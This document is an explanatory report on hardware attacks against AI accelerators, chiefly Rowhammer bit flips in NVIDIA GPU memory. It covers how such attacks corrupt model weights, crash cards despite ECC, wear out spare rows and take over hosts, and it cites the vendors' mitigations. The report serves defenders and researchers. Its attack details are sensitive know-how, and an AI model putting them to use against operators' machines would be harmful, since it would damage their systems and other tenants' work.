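# Ransomware, Denial of Service and Data Corruption through Compromised AI Hardware

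## AI accelerators and the ways they can be attacked

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designs specifically for machine learning. Large AI models run almost entirely on such chips, so anyone who can interfere with them can harm a model without touching its training or its prompts. An intruder might change numbers in the chip's memory to make the model's answers wrong, stop the chip from working, or lock the owner out of the server that contains it and demand money. How feasible each attack is depends on which part of the machine the intruder can reach.

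### From stored weights to an answer

An accelerator sits in a server and connects over a link called PCIe to the main processor (CPU), which runs the operating system. Engineers call the CPU and its memory the "host". Before a model can run, the host reads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from storage and sends them over PCIe to the accelerator's own memory. Workstation and graphics cards mostly use GDDR memory, while most data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the accelerator's processor.

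Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes the next steps on a TPU. The host streams the input, for instance a user's question in numerical form, into a queue, and the chip moves it into HBM. The chip then loads weights from HBM into its matrix unit, a grid of 128 by 128 small circuits (256 by 256 on newer versions) that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. The input flows through this grid, each circuit passes its result to the next, and the chip does not access memory again until the multiplication is finished. The chip puts finished results in an outgoing queue, and the host copies them into its own memory. A GPU spreads the arithmetic over thousands of more flexible units, but the data takes much the same route. The results return to the host through the driver, the program the operating system uses to control the device.

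*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google researchers, uses an example to explain why the weights stay in the accelerator's memory. In the example, 32 TPUs share a model of 200 billion weights, at two bytes each. Each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes, which it can read from HBM in about 10 milliseconds, and it must do so at every step of generating text. PCIe is close to a hundred times slower, so fetching the weights from the host would take most of a second per step. Operators therefore load the weights once and keep them in HBM. For security, this means that an error in a stored weight enters every answer that uses that weight until somebody reloads the model, whereas an error in a single multiplication spoils at most the answer in progress.

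### Drivers, page tables and the management controller

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of control on an NVIDIA GPU. A user's program has the least privilege and must ask the driver for memory, permission to start work and data transfers. The driver runs on the host with the full privileges of the operating system. On the GPU itself, a small extra processor runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. In recent data-centre GPUs, another small processor checks NVIDIA's digital signature on this firmware before launching it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025).

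Page tables keep one program out of another's memory. A program uses only virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical addresses using a table that the driver has written for that program. Each table entry gives the number of a physical page, a block of memory of at least four kilobytes. On NVIDIA GPUs these tables are stored in the GPU's own memory, so whatever can corrupt a model's weights might also corrupt a table. A damaged table entry is far more dangerous than a damaged weight, because it can send a program's reads and writes to a page that belongs to someone else.

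GPUs can also read and write the host's main memory without involving the CPU, which is called direct memory access. The IOMMU, a piece of hardware between the devices and main memory, restricts each device to the regions that the operating system has opened to it, but it doesn't control what the device writes there. Some regions have to stay open so that the driver and the GPU can exchange messages, and Lin and colleagues took over a host through these regions with the IOMMU switched on.

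The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer in the server that lets administrators configure or restart the machine remotely. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, says BMCs run separately from the operating system and work "even when the system is shut down". Gu and colleagues note that administrators can also reach the GPU's settings through the BMC. NSA (2023), the US signals-intelligence agency, warned that BMC firmware is "highly privileged" and that attackers who take over a BMC could use it to switch off security features and alter data on any attached storage. On a server that keeps its model files locally, that data would include the weights.

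### Corrupted results, denial of service, extortion

Security specialists classify harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the computation without authority, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses these properties to classify eleven types of attack on AI systems. Ten work mainly through data, prompts, code or the model itself. The other is Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory cells by reading neighbouring rows very often.

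Corrupted results are a loss of integrity. The worst case is silent data corruption, a wrong value that no error check detects. Denial of service is a loss of availability, whether it lasts a few minutes during a restart or continues until a replacement chip arrives.

Extortionists can make money from a loss of integrity or availability, but in practice they have mostly targeted availability. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines ransomware as malicious software that encrypts an organisation's data and demands payment for restoring access. Attackers may also steal the data and demand a further payment to keep it secret, which adds a loss of confidentiality. The guide notes that ransomware, unlike quiet theft, has an immediate and known effect on operations. Extortion differs from silent corruption in the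 same way. A saboteur who wants a model to keep giving bad answers benefits from staying unnoticed, while an extortionist must reveal the damage and persuade the victim that payment will end it. Corrupting the weights in GPU memory gives an extortionist little leverage unless they can keep doing it, because an operator with a clean copy can reload them. Controlling whether the server starts gives an extortionist much more leverage.

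### Observing a computation and disturbing it

Hardware attacks also differ in what they do to the machine. A side-channel attack only observes it. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as physical traces that such an attack can exploit. *Hardware Security* (2021), a chapter of the cybersecurity reference work CyBOK, stresses that the device keeps operating normally throughout, which makes such attacks hard to notice. A direct attack changes or stops the computation. CyBOK calls this a fault attack and describes the outcome as "faulty or no outputs", which corresponds closely to corrupted results and denial of service.

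A side-channel attack therefore causes neither of those harms by itself, but it can prepare for them. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used differences in timing to learn when the driver was creating new page tables, and only then set about corrupting one. Disturbing a chip can likewise be a step towards theft, so the method of an attack does not determine its purpose. CyBOK gives the example of a common shortcut for computing digital signatures, where one correct and one faulty signature are enough to work out the secret key.

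### Five positions an attacker can hold

The easiest position for an attacker to obtain is that of a tenant, a customer who rents computing time on someone else's hardware. Several tenants may share one GPU, either in turns or at the same time, and each is allowed to run their own code on it. To become a tenant, an attacker needs an account and some money. The driver and the page tables separate the attacker from the other tenants.

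An attacker can also run a program on the victim's own machine, but must first get it there, perhaps inside a tool that the victim installs. The machine need not be shared with other tenants. The attacker starts with an ordinary user's rights and tries to gain control of the whole computer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same University of Toronto group, covers both this attacker and the malicious tenant, neither of whom needs an administrator's password.

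An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, may control the operating system, the BMC or the firmware of the devices. According to Gu and colleagues, such an attacker can install other firmware on a GPU, move it from one customer's virtual machine to another's, or detach it. They examined NVIDIA's version of confidential computing, which runs work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The design aims to protect confidentiality and integrity even against a hostile administrator. It does not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the host can launch denial-of-service attacks "at will". An administrator therefore does not need bit flips or other subtle techniques to carry out ransomware or denial-of-service attacks.

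An attacker with physical access, such as a technician or burglar, can tap the wires between the CPU and the GPU. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack that extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic. The attacker can also disturb a chip's clock or power supply, heat it, or, with more expensive equipment, open the package and aim a laser at the circuit. Gu and colleagues leave the most invasive methods out of their analysis, partly because opening a modern GPU package is likely to ruin the chip. Although that risk would deter a spy, it would not stop an attacker who wants to disable the chip.

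Suppliers have the deepest access. A designer or manufacturer can add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuits, before the customer receives the chip. *HAMLOCK* (2025), a study of an attack combining an altered chip with an altered model, assumes an attacker inside a chip foundry or design house who can edit the files that describe the circuit. Few people hold such a position, but almost anyone can become a tenant, so a modest attack that works for tenants may deserve more attention than a devastating one that only a chip foundry could carry out.

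### One, two and three flipped bits

Many of these attacks, and many accidents, involve a bit flip, in which a stored bit changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without anyone writing to it. The usual defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory system can detect and repair small errors. The common form repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two.

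A simple error-correcting code shows why this limit exists. Suppose the memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The decoder reads the four bits and looks for the valid pattern that differs from them in the fewest places.

| Bits flipped in 0000 | Pattern found | Decoder's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000 | Correct data |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, since 0000 and 1111 are equally close | No usable data |
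| Three | 0111 | "Restores" 1111 | Wrong data and no alarm |

Real codes use far fewer check bits. *GPUThor* (Lin et al.) reports two bytes of them for every 32 bytes of data on NVIDIA's workstation cards. The same logic applies because any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. Three flips can leave the data one flip away from a wrong valid pattern, and the decoder then changes the data to that pattern. Other sets of three flips leave the data more than one flip from every valid pattern, and the decoder reports an error.

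A double flip is an uncorrectable error, which the error-correcting code detects but cannot repair. Its effects depend on the product. On workstation cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, it aborts every program on the GPU and leaves the card unusable until a reset, according to the *GPUThor* paper. Data-centre GPUs with HBM can often limit the damage. If the hardware contains the error, the system takes the faulty page out of use and unaffected applications continue without a reset, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. NVIDIA lists this containment as a feature of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations.

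ECC thus gives up some availability to protect integrity, and most operators would rather have a crash than a wrong answer. But an attacker who can flip two bits in the same block can use ECC to stop the machine. If an operator has switched ECC off, even a single flip goes unnoticed.

### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory demonstrations give the strongest proof that an attack is possible. Researchers carry out the attack on a named product and count the results, as *GPUThor* did on four models of NVIDIA card. The proof holds only under the conditions of the experiment. *GPUBreach*, for example, assumed that ECC was off. A successful demonstration also does not show how often criminals attempt the same attack.

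In other experiments, researchers change a few of a model's weights in software and measure how much worse the model becomes. This shows what flipping those bits would do, but not whether an attacker could flip them. Work on hardware Trojans usually relies on design-stage simulation because manufacturing a modern chip to test an idea costs too much. A circuit that works in simulation may still fail in a real chip, or inspection may detect it.

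Failure records from working data centres cover large numbers of real machines over months, but almost all the faults in them are accidental. They are therefore good evidence of how often hardware produces errors and what effects those errors have, but poor evidence about attackers.

Only incident reports can establish that someone has carried out an attack, and few exist for accelerators. *HAMLOCK* acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving such chips. Kiribuchi and colleagues found in 2025 that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that links techniques against AI systems to documented examples, had no entry for Rowhammer. The lack of reports is some evidence against ransomware attacks, because victims know they have been attacked, though they often keep quiet. It is weaker evidence against silent corruption, which could go on for a long time without producing any report.

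Test results for a defence need a date, because they cover only the attacks known at the time. Until 2026, switching on ECC had stopped every published Rowhammer attack on GPUs, and NVIDIA recommended it for that reason. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues then produced enough bit flips to crash a GPU with ECC on, and to take control of the computer that contained it.

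## Laboratory attacks that flip bits in GPU memory

GPUThor is the latest of five Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA cards that university researchers have published since July 2025. The first produced eight bit flips in roughly 30 hours. GPUThor produces about one a second on the most vulnerable card, and on at least one model it also works with error correction switched on.

### How reading one row damages the next

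GDDR and HBM are forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows of one or two kilobytes, and tens of thousands of rows make up a bank. To read anything in a row, the memory must first open the whole row, which copies its contents into a buffer that the bank's rows share. Charge constantly leaks out of the cells, so the memory refreshes every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6.

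Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes their cells leak charge faster. A single opening does no harm, but if a program opens the same row many thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can leak so much charge that its bit flips. The program never accesses that cell and needs no permission to use it. Page tables can't prevent this because they don't affect the electrical interaction between rows.

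The number of openings needed for a flip has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more densely. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite about 139,000 openings for DDR3, an older generation of ordinary computer memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues measured minimums between 12,300 and 15,800 on four graphics cards. GPU memory is thus about as vulnerable to bit flips as DDR4. Researchers had been attacking DDR4 for years, but nobody had flipped bits this way on a separate graphics card before 2025.

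### Why GPUs seemed hard to attack

An attacker needs to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, but NVIDIA doesn't publish this, and even an administrator cannot see the physical addresses. The Toronto group behind GPUHammer sorted the memory into banks and rows by timing reads from many pairs of addresses. If a program alternates between two addresses in different rows of the same bank, the bank has to close one row and open the other every time, so the reads take measurably longer. The group still didn't know which rows were physically adjacent. Hu, Brown and colleagues found in *GDDRHammer* that consecutive row numbers often do not correspond to physical neighbours, and they located the true neighbours by recording which rows caused flips in which others.

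GDDR6 chips also have a built-in defence called target row refresh, which detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Because it can track only a few rows at once, attackers open many other rows as decoys to keep it from detecting the row they care about. This technique comes from attacks on ordinary computers. Its drawback is that every decoy uses up time before the next refresh.

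Slow reads and frequent refreshes limit how often an attacker can open a row of GPU memory. Hu and colleagues put the delay of a read at about 300 nanoseconds, five times that of a CPU. GPU memory also tends to refresh sooner, after 22 milliseconds on the card that the GPUHammer team measured. Hu and colleagues estimate that an attacker who makes one read at a time and includes enough decoys can open the important row fewer than 6,000 times between refreshes, well short of the number needed to flip a bit. The GPUHammer team spread the reads over many parallel threads and got close to the highest rate that the memory allows, around 500,000 openings per refresh period. Most of these went to decoys. The important row received about 17,000, only slightly more than the minimum for a flip, which helps to explain why the first attack found so few flips.

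To do better, an attacker would have to open that row more often than the decoys. Earlier attempts had failed because GPUs save time by merging repeated requests for the same row, so several reads open it only once. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues found a way to divide the requests among threads that prevents this merging. They also inferred that target row refresh acts far less often than earlier work had assumed. These findings let them open the row about 110,000 times per refresh period.

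### Eight flips and a ruined image model

The GPUHammer team attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 that cloud companies also rent out. They hammered four memory banks and found eight bit flips, at least one in each bank. They then used such flips on five well-known image-recognition models and cut accuracy by between 56% and 80%. On the attack's website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report that a single flip reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among a thousand categories. One flip can have this effect because it can change a bit that sets the scale of a weight, making the weight enormously larger.

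For the attack to work, the attacker and the victim must share the card, for example by taking turns on it, and their data must lie in the same memory bank. The attacker must find weak cells in their own memory and then get the victim's weights placed over one of them. ECC must also be off. Hu and colleagues say this is the default on GPUs with GDDR6 because error correction takes up memory and reduces speed. The GPUHammer team measured a slowdown of up to 10% when an A6000 ran machine-learning models with ECC on.

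### From the graphics card to the host

Three further attacks that became public in April 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, corrupt page tables instead of model weights. If a flip changes the page number in a table entry, the entry may point to a page that holds another table. The attacker can then edit that second table like ordinary data and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. Each entry also records whether its page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so an attacker who can edit entries may be able to reach the host's memory too.

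Hu and colleagues used this method to read and write all of a host's memory from an ordinary user's program. They also ran the only large survey of cards so far. Of 17 nominally identical RTX A6000s, 16 produced bit flips, with between 233 and 4,051 per gigabyte of memory tested. In four banks of one A6000, their technique produced 379 flips and GPUHammer's produced 11. They found no flips on eight cards from NVIDIA's newer Ada generation.

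A press account quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an "RTX 6000", which is probably the A6000, the model that *GPUThor* lists for GeForge. The RTX 3060 result matters because this gaming card is the kind found in home and office computers, which may never have a second tenant but do run downloaded programs.

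The three attacks differ in whether they can get past the IOMMU. Lin and colleagues report that GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host with the IOMMU off, and that Ubuntu Linux commonly leaves it off by default. Their own attack, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU on and ended with a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights. Their hammering yielded only 5.6 flips per bank on average, but a takeover requires just one flip in the right place, and the effort goes into finding it.

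GPUHammer and these three attacks all failed against ECC because they caused so few bit flips that two almost never fell in the same protected block.

### GPUThor and error correction

In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank. They also ran GPUHammer's method on the same cards for comparison. ECC was off for both methods.

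| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | about 72,000 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | about 75,000 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | about 377,000 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | about 114,000 | 53 |

The flips per gigabyte are projected from four banks, which make up only 1% to 2% of each card's memory. The projections are probably close, because banks on the same card had similar numbers of flips. On the A5000, the worst bank had about 32,000 flips and the average bank about 24,000. The best published attack on DDR4 produces up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so the A5000 is not much more resistant to bit flips than the worst ordinary computer memory.

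With so many flips, an attacker quickly finds a useful one. On the A6000 with ECC off, complete takeover of the host took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

The last column of the table matters for ECC, which protects data in 16-byte blocks on these cards. The researchers counted 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three, both on the A5000. These counts come from runs with ECC off, so they only indicate what ECC would have had to deal with. Some press reports, including The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, have wrongly presented them as failures of ECC.

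The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards did not let them turn ECC on. In four banks of the A6000, they produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one case of silent data corruption. In that case, three bits flipped in one block and the decoder changed a fourth. The card counted this as a corrected error, so anyone who read the log would have concluded that ECC had worked.

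Attackers can also exploit uncorrectable errors. After detecting one, the card lets running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds before it stops them, and during that time they can still use the damaged data. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for corrupting a page table, and Lin and colleagues took over the host within those 10 milliseconds. This version needed the IOMMU to be off, while the version that used the silent error worked with it on. In both versions, the attacker first had to spend about four days searching for suitable flips without setting off an error, after which the attack on the GPU's memory took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that no other tenant was using the card. The Next Web reported that the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

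### Denial of service by uncorrectable error

Crashing the card is much easier than taking over the host, because on these workstation cards any uncorrectable error stops every tenant's work until a reset.

The A6000 averaged 23.5 uncorrectable errors per bank in a day of hammering, or about one an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a rate of one every two hours, based on a single bank that had 11 errors in a day. The Next Web also reports a reset every two hours. The paper's average is the better estimate because it covers four banks, although an attacker who picked a less vulnerable bank would get the slower rate.

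How much working time this costs depends on the length of the recovery. Lin and colleagues use records from a data centre where restarting a whole server after a GPU failure took 0.3 hours on average, and they round this elsewhere to "up to 20 minutes". Availability is the share of time in which the card is usable:

availability = time between errors ÷ (time between errors + recovery time)

With one error per hour of operation and 20 minutes of recovery, the system operates for 60 of every 80 minutes, or 75% of the time. The paper reports a loss of 22.7%, about five and a half hours a day, because it uses a recovery time of 18 minutes and the exact error rate. The result changes considerably with the error rate.

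| Time between errors | Basis | Availability with 20-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | One bank of an A6000 | 86% |
| 1 hour | Average of four banks of an A6000 | 75% |
| 20 minutes | The researchers' estimate for an A5000 | 50% |

The A5000 figure is the least certain, since nobody has tested that card with ECC on.

The loss would be larger for someone training a model, because each crash also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume. With a checkpoint every half hour, an average crash would waste 15 minutes of computing on top of the 20 minutes of recovery, and the useful share of the time would fall from 75% to about 56%. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker gets back on the same card and resumes hammering as soon as it restarts. Each crash also ends the attacker's program, and a provider might notice that the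 same customer was present each time. The attack is a poor basis for extortion because the provider can end it by closing the attacker's account or moving the victim to another card.

### Wearing out the spare rows

Repeated errors have a more lasting effect. NVIDIA (2023) explains in *NVIDIA GPU Memory Error Management* that its recent GPUs keep spare memory rows in each bank. After an uncorrectable error, the card permanently retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. This works well for ageing memory, where errors come from failing cells, but Rowhammer causes the same errors in healthy rows, so the card retires rows that would otherwise have worked for years.

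Each bank has eight spare rows. A ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank, or more than 512 replacements across the whole card, sets a failure flag. The flag can also appear earlier if an error hits a row that the card has already replaced. If NVIDIA's diagnostic software confirms the flag, the card qualifies for return as defective.

At one error per hour of hammering, an attacker would need just under 12 hours to cause nine errors, including eight 20-minute recoveries between them. In the laboratory, the flag appeared within 18 hours, or about one error every two hours. The Hacker News reported the same rate, so the two figures may well come from the same slow bank. Reaching the overall limit of 512 errors would take about four weeks at the faster rate, so an attacker would do better to concentrate on a single bank.

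Lin and colleagues present this mainly as a risk of warranty fraud, in which the owner of an old card could hammer it until it qualified for a free replacement. But a malicious tenant could do the same to a provider's card. The provider would then have to either keep using a card that its own diagnostics flag as defective or take it out of service until a new one arrives. If the provider keeps using it, the same errors can recur after every reset, because damaged rows stay in use once a bank has no spares left.

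The effect on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 should be milder, because they can normally contain an uncorrectable error without a reset. NVIDIA notes that rare errors escape this containment and can affect everything on the GPU. Nobody has yet produced either kind of error on these products by hammering, so the containment is untested against a deliberate attack.

### What NVIDIA advises

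NVIDIA learned of GPUHammer in January 2025 and confirmed the problem. In a July 2025 notice quoted by The Hacker News, the company pointed out that the researchers had attacked a card with ECC off and had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". It recommended switching ECC on, and that advice remained sound for 13 months. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that the newer Hopper and Blackwell products with error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically.

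Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August before publishing. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, according to a summary of its new guidance by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. OSG warns that ECC alone is not complete protection. A driver update alone does not solve the problem either. Operators should also watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows, reconsider who shares a GPU with whom, and choose data-centre products where they need greater assurance.

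NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block the takeover of the host or substantially limit it. The experiments support only the claim that it limits the takeover. With ECC on, the IOMMU blocks the takeover that uses uncorrectable errors, which are fairly common, so the attacker has to rely on silent errors. The researchers found just one silent error across four banks, but it was enough for a takeover. The IOMMU doesn't protect against crashes, because they happen entirely on the card.

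The researchers go further than NVIDIA and advise providers not to share a GPU between customers who do not trust each other. That would stop one customer from crashing another's work or corrupting its model weights, but it would not help someone who runs a malicious program on their own machine. A lasting solution probably requires new memory with stronger error-correcting codes or better refresh defences.

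All five attacks targeted GPUs made by NVIDIA, so they provide no direct evidence about whether those made by its competitor AMD are vulnerable.

### Memory that has not flipped

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on a range of other rented cards and found no flips. These included an RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X, a faster variant of graphics memory; several Ada-generation cards; and the A30, a data-centre GPU with HBM2. Hu and colleagues' eight Ada cards, whose memory they describe as GDDR6X, had produced none either. The Next Web says the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, the newest type of graphics memory, but the paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested and leaves such cards to future work.

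The lack of bit flips on the A10 is puzzling, because the card has the same GA102 processor design as the A5000 and A6000 and, according to OSG, also uses GDDR6. The researchers suggest that target row refresh may work differently on the cards without flips, or that their memory may be less vulnerable. Either way, "Ampere with GDDR6" is too broad a description of the cards at risk.

Bits in HBM can flip too. The GPUHammer paper mentions earlier test-board experiments in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 row openings, not many more than GDDR6 needs. Researchers can control the memory directly on a test board, but on a GPU they have to get past its defences using ordinary programs, and nobody has yet reported doing this with HBM.

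Much of the concern about data centres involves the A100, an HBM-based GPU that many companies have used to train and run large models. Lin and colleagues did not test it, but they point out that it relies on the same class of error-correcting code as the workstation cards, so three flips in one block could also get past its error correction and make a takeover possible. The Next Web calls this an open question and notes that NVIDIA has not answered it. The argument is sound, but it assumes flips that nobody has produced on an A100. The closest evidence comes from the A30, which belongs to the same GA100 chip family and showed none. An attack on the A100 therefore looks unlikely with today's methods, but methods change quickly. On the A6000, the 2025 technique produced 22 flips and the 2026 technique produced 57,247.

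### From a test bench to a fleet

Hu and colleagues' survey is the best evidence that these results apply to more than a few cards. Bits flipped in 16 of the 17 A6000s tested, so an operator with a rack of A6000s should assume that nearly all of them are vulnerable. However, all 25 cards in the survey and the A6000 used for GPUThor had memory made by Samsung. Whether cards with another manufacturer's memory behave the same way is unknown.

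It is harder to say how many machines meet the other conditions. An attacker needs a vulnerable card, permission to run code on it and, for most of the attacks, ECC or the IOMMU switched off. No study has counted how many providers rent out such cards with those settings, or how many let strangers share them. The provider that the Toronto group used had ECC off on all three rented GPU models and gave customers no way to change it. According to the GPUHammer paper, Amazon and Google let customers switch it off. Most large models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, so the known attacks mainly threaten workstations, smaller clouds and research clusters.

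The researchers also had advantages that a tenant would lack. They could reset their own A6000 whenever it crashed, and they used administrator tools to stop it from replacing damaged rows so they could keep studying those rows. A tenant would have to wait for the provider to reset the card and might then get a different one. One error an hour is therefore closer to an upper limit for that card than to a forecast.

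Attackers could build on the code for GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, which is already public. The GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference in The Hague where it was due to present the paper, but it is unclear whether the release went ahead.

There are no publicly known uses of GPU Rowhammer outside a laboratory. This is mildly reassuring about takeovers, since an intruder who controls a host tends to leave other traces. It is less reassuring about crashes, because an operator whose A6000 has an uncorrectable error, recovers after a reset and fails again the next day would normally suspect bad memory and send the card back.

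## Experiments on what altered numbers do to a model

A flipped bit in a graphics card's memory matters to users only if it changes the model's answers. To find out when it does, researchers usually edit a model's weights in software and test it again, which is easy enough to repeat hundreds of times. In some of these experiments a model keeps working after many thousands of flips, and in others it fails completely after one, depending mostly on which bits change.

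### How far one flip can move a weight

Computers store fractions in a binary form of scientific notation. The 16-bit floating-point format, FP16, uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the fraction, which supplies the digits. For ordinary numbers the value is

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

where E is the number in the exponent bits and F the number in the fraction bits. A weight of 0.5 has E = 14, or 01110 in binary, and F = 0. If the top exponent bit flips, 01110 becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768.

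| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

When a weight of 0.5 is stored in the 16-bit format FP16, 15 of the 16 possible single-bit flips leave it between −0.5 and 1. The remaining flip changes the top exponent bit, which is 0 in every weight with a magnitude below 2, including nearly all the weights in a typical language model. Flipping that bit to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. BF16, another 16-bit format common in large models, has eight exponent bits to FP16's five, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

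To save memory, operators often convert weights to 8-bit integers (INT8), which are whole numbers from −128 to 127 that are multiplied by a shared scale factor. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 64 into −64. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.64 to −0.64. A single bit flip can't change an INT8 weight by more than 128 times the scale factor. But the scale factor is often a floating-point number, and a flip that changes it by a large amount would distort every weight that shares it.

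### How one large weight swamps a layer

Each output of a layer is a sum of the layer's inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Take a layer with three outputs whose inputs are 1, 2 and −1. If the weights for the first output are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, that output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1. If the weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, the first output jumps to 32,768.5. The other two outputs, say −0.5 and 2, don't change because they use different weights.

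The next step distorts the other outputs. Language models regularly rescale the numbers that pass between layers to keep them in a manageable range, often by dividing each number by the root mean square of the whole set.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact layer | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Intact layer, rescaled | 0.76 | −0.38 | 1.51 |
| After the flip | 32,768.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| After the flip, rescaled | 1.73 | −0.00003 | 0.0001 |

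The next layer now receives almost nothing from outputs 2 and 3. Almost any other input would give nearly the same result, 1.73 or −1.73 followed by two values close to zero, so most of the information about the user's question is gone. Real layers have thousands of outputs, which weakens the effect, but with 4,096 outputs of ordinary size, the same flip would still shrink the others by a factor of about 500.

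If the first input had been 2, the product would have been 65,536, slightly more than the largest number FP16 can hold. The chip would then record infinity. Rescaling infinity gives "not a number", an error value that spreads to every later result that depends on it. An operator would probably notice this error quickly.

In the INT8 version, flipping the top bit changes the first output by only 1.28, an error small enough for the thousands of other terms to mask. However, a few positions in a language model tend to carry much larger inputs than the rest, and a wrong weight does more damage when it multiplies one of these large inputs. This probably helps explain why 8-bit models can also fail after a few well-chosen flips.

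### Random flips

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested an INT8 version of OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights. Each of the 500 trials flipped three in every 10,000 bits of the weights under test, chosen at random. That is roughly 200,000 flips per trial, a density six or seven times what GPUThor reached on its most vulnerable card. Most trials left the model close to normal. In 26 trials (5.2%), its perplexity rose above 100, meaning it was as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among more than 100 equally likely words.

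The team then replayed the flips from representative failures one at a time. In some cases, a single flip was enough to reproduce the collapse. If every failure had come from one such bit, about one bit in four million would be critical, or fewer than 200 in the part of the model they tested. Random flips are thus dangerous mainly because one of them may hit a critical bit.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports results for a version of Phi, a family of small language models from Microsoft, on 13 benchmarks. A software tool flipped bits in randomly chosen weights while the model was reading its prompt. Average accuracy was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two flips in the same weight. This two-point difference could come from rare, severe failures, since the average would fall by the same amount if one extra run in 31 scored zero and the rest did not change.

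The researchers tested double bit flips because ECC often repairs single ones. But with the common form of ECC on, a double flip would normally stop the program before the model could use the damaged weight, so their result applies best to memory without ECC.

Errors can also arise in the arithmetic while the stored weights stay intact. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) extended a fault-injection tool for NVIDIA GPUs to flip bits in the results of individual instructions while a language model ran. *ReaLM* (2025) simulated timing errors, which occur when a circuit does not finish a calculation before the chip reads the result. It put these errors in the more significant bits because real timing errors often affect those. A test that gives every bit an equal chance of flipping may therefore understate the harm from such faults.

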